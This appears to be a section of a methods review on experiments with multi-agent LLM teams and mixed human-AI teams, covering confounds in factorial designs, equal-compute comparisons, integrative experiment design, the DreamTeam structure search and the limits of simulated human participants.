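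*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that corrected a confound in earlier comparisons. Each model in those comparisons had a different kind of persona, so the researchers couldn't tell whether personas, models or communication caused the differences. The smaller experiment used DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, for every team of three and tested every combination of two kinds of persona and two ways of communicating. In one way of communicating, the agents saw the whole conversation from the start, and in the other, they began by writing privately. This design separates the effects of personas and communication, but it can't show whether an effect of communication comes from who sees a message or when they see it.

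A factorial plan can also become unbalanced in practice. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) started with two types each of authority, role and cooperation, which makes eight combinations. The researchers turned these into 12 variants, some of which also differed in whether agents on the same model or on different models reviewed the work. Two variants may therefore differ in more than the three planned factors.

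Yan and colleagues crossed three tasks with six kinds of group. This design separates the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their personas. But every group had three members, so each added agent replaced a human, and the experiment can't show whether a change came from adding an agent or removing a person.

### Giving every team the same budget

Larger agent teams usually use more computing, which might explain any gain in performance. Kim and colleagues controlled for this by giving each agent structure they compared the same total computing budget. *PACE* (2026) summarises other studies with similar controls. In one, Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate between agents often did no better than a majority vote when both could generate the same amount of text.

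Setting equal budgets is harder than it sounds. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and a team of agents working in sequence the same allowance of thinking tokens, which cover a model's reasoning before it answers. These are the results on one set of questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent's accuracy | Team's accuracy | Visible words, single agent | Visible words, team |
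|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 46.2% | 138 | 527 |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50.7% | 254 | 458 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 51.6% | 275 | 569 |

The team did better than the single agent with the smallest allowance of thinking tokens, but worse with the larger ones. The allowance didn't cover the text the agents wrote outside their thinking, though. With an allowance of 100 tokens, the team wrote almost four times as many visible words as the single agent, which may explain its advantage. With an allowance of 10,000, both the team and the single agent used only about 1,200 thinking tokens by one count. The researchers considered the available counts unreliable, so they matched the allowances they requested rather than the tokens used.

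Comparisons on an equal budget can show whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents is worthwhile, but not whether a team is worth having for someone willing to pay for more computing. In a mixed team, the budget should also include human time. Two ticket-machine teams may use the same number of tokens while one takes 20 minutes of the designer's time and the other takes two hours.

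### Changing what members understand

Experimenters could vary shared understanding from the start, because analysts can easily go wrong by controlling for it afterwards. In some teams, every member could get the same brief, while in others, members could get briefs that define finished work differently. Within each group, only some teams would have a direct link between the drafting and review agents. If the link helped only the teams with conflicting briefs, it would probably be working by letting members sort out their differences.

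The brief would have to change how similar the members' understanding is without changing how accurate it is. Otherwise a team might improve because it had better information rather than because its members agreed. One solution is to include teams that share a wrong brief, such as one with the four-screen limit that left the ticket machine with tiny text.

Kotalwar and colleagues' memory-only teams come close to such an experiment. The shared memory raised the three-person team's score from 0.63 to 0.69 but lowered the score of the agent and researcher from 0.68 to 0.64, and either change could be due to chance. Writing the memory also led members to discuss more, with the average number of messages in the three-person teams rising from about 6 to 15. To separate the effect of the memory from that of the discussion, researchers could give one team's finished memory to another team that hadn't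 discussed it. They should also question each member separately, because members who share a document may still understand it differently.

Such an experiment can show what a change in understanding does, but it can't fully show how much of a link's effect comes through understanding, because agreement reached by working together may affect members differently from agreement that comes from a brief.

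### Sampling from a map of possible experiments

Better individual experiments may not be enough if nobody can combine their results. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a problem in research on whether human groups outperform people working alone, where a century of experiments has produced conflicting results. Each research team chose its own task, group size, incentives and time limit, often without recording why, so a later reviewer can't tell which differences caused the conflict.

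One proposal is integrative experiment design. Researchers first list every feature that might matter and treat each possible experiment as a point on a map with one dimension per feature. They then run experiments at points spread across the map and build a model that predicts the results elsewhere. Finally, they test the model at new points and revise it. By the proposal's estimate, the map for experiments on group performance could have more than 50 dimensions. Even 20 dimensions with two settings each make over a million possible experiments, so researchers have to sample them.

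*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) used the method with 7,100 people and no agents. Players decided how much to put into a fund that the game multiplied and divided equally, and in some games they could pay to punish others. The researchers varied 14 features, including group size (from 2 to 20) and whether players could chat. They ran 320 conditions once each, to cover as many combinations of features as possible, and then ran 40 new ones repeatedly to test their predictions.

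On average, punishment reduced the groups' efficiency, a measure of their total earnings, by 11% in the first set and 5.5% in the second. But the effect ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain, depending on the game. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of the effect, and most of the important features interacted. For example, the amount by which longer games improved the effect of punishment depended on whether players could chat. The researchers' models predicted the results of new experiments better than laypeople and experts did.

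Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, which had thousands of participants and included group size and communication among its features, is a good model for research on mixed teams. But even there, the effect of group size depends on what is held constant as the group grows. The researchers set how much each coin in the shared fund returned to each player. If that return is half a coin, the game must double the fund in a group of four and multiply it by ten in a group of 20. Fixing the multiplier instead would make contributing less worthwhile for each member of the larger group. Researchers have to choose between these two approaches however many combinations of features they test.

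Critics can also object that whoever decides what belongs on the map may leave out the feature that matters most. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the map doesn't have to be right at first. If experiments at the same point give different results, the map is probably missing a feature, which researchers can add. But this method can't detect a feature that is the same in every experiment. If every team in a study has one human, for instance, researchers can't tell from the data whether adding a second would change the results.

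*Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform that should make such research with real people easier. Researchers specify the numbers of humans and agents, their chat channels, instructions and permissions in one file, so another laboratory can change one setting and rerun the experiment. The experiments described so far have mostly involved pairs. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that develops the platform, so they have an interest in its success.

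### Searching for a team that works

Someone who only wants a good team may not need to know why it is good. *In Search of the Dream Team* (Zhou, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) presents DreamTeam, a system that tries different arrangements while a team works and keeps those that seem to help. The researchers tested it on all-human teams of three, which played ten rounds of a word game.

DreamTeam chose between three kinds of hierarchy, three patterns of interaction, five norms for making decisions, three for feedback and three for how members engaged with one another, which makes 405 possible arrangements. After each round, it used the team's score to update its estimate of how promising each option was, then picked the next options at random, giving the more promising ones a higher chance. It also limited how many dimensions changed at once and made some changes, such as to the hierarchy,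 mostly early on.

DreamTeam's teams averaged 6.6 points a round, compared with 4.8 for teams that received no instructions and 4.5 for teams whose manager chose the arrangement. A version that searched without limits on change scored 4.7, and about half of its teams began to ignore its instructions. Limiting the pace of change therefore seems to have mattered as much as the search. The samples were small. The paper gives the number of teams as 35 in one place and 45 in another, and 45 fits the 135 participants.

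No two of the nine DreamTeam teams ended with the same arrangement. This is weak evidence that different teams need different structures, though Zhou and colleagues take it as support for that theory. If nine teams each picked one of the 405 arrangements at random, there would be a 91% chance that no two matched. Each team could also try at most about 2.5% of the arrangements in its ten rounds, and its last one may not have been its best. A stronger test would be to have teams swap their final arrangements and see whether their scores fell.

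The search also can't separate the effects of the settings from those of practice, because a team gains experience as its arrangement changes. A researcher can avoid this problem for the agents by starting many identical copies from the same point and giving each a different arrangement, so that no copy has learned from an earlier arrangement. But the designer who works with all the copies will still remember the previous attempts.

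### Simulated people and better reporting

Simulated humans can be copied in the same way, so Kotalwar and colleagues could run 1,482 sessions with the same data specialist and researcher. With real people, they would have needed hundreds of participants, or the same few for weeks. Researchers can use such simulations to choose which combinations to test on people.

Experiments with simulated humans can't show what happens when a person replaces an agent. Kotalwar and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the simulated humans, so the two differed only in their instructions and in what they could see and do. The simulated humans never got tired, took breaks or stopped reading the messages. Adding a second simulated human therefore didn't test the limits of human attention, which might explain most of the effect of changing the ratio of humans to agents in a real team.

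*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated teams with real teams that carried out the same rescue mission. This is a useful check, but a simulation could match the average real team and still mispredict the effect of adding a member. To test that, researchers would have to add a member to both the real and the simulated teams and compare the effects.

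Better reporting takes much less work than any of these experiments. Hughes and Habli offer a checklist of 12 questions, including how many humans and AIs the team has, what roles they perform, who leads and how they communicate. Reviewers couldn't use the answers to separate the effects within a study, but they could use them to find studies that differ in only one respect. The checklist has no question about which model the agents use, how much computing power they have or what understanding the members share. Two teams could therefore have the same 12 answers even if one used GPT-4o and the other used a model from late 2026.
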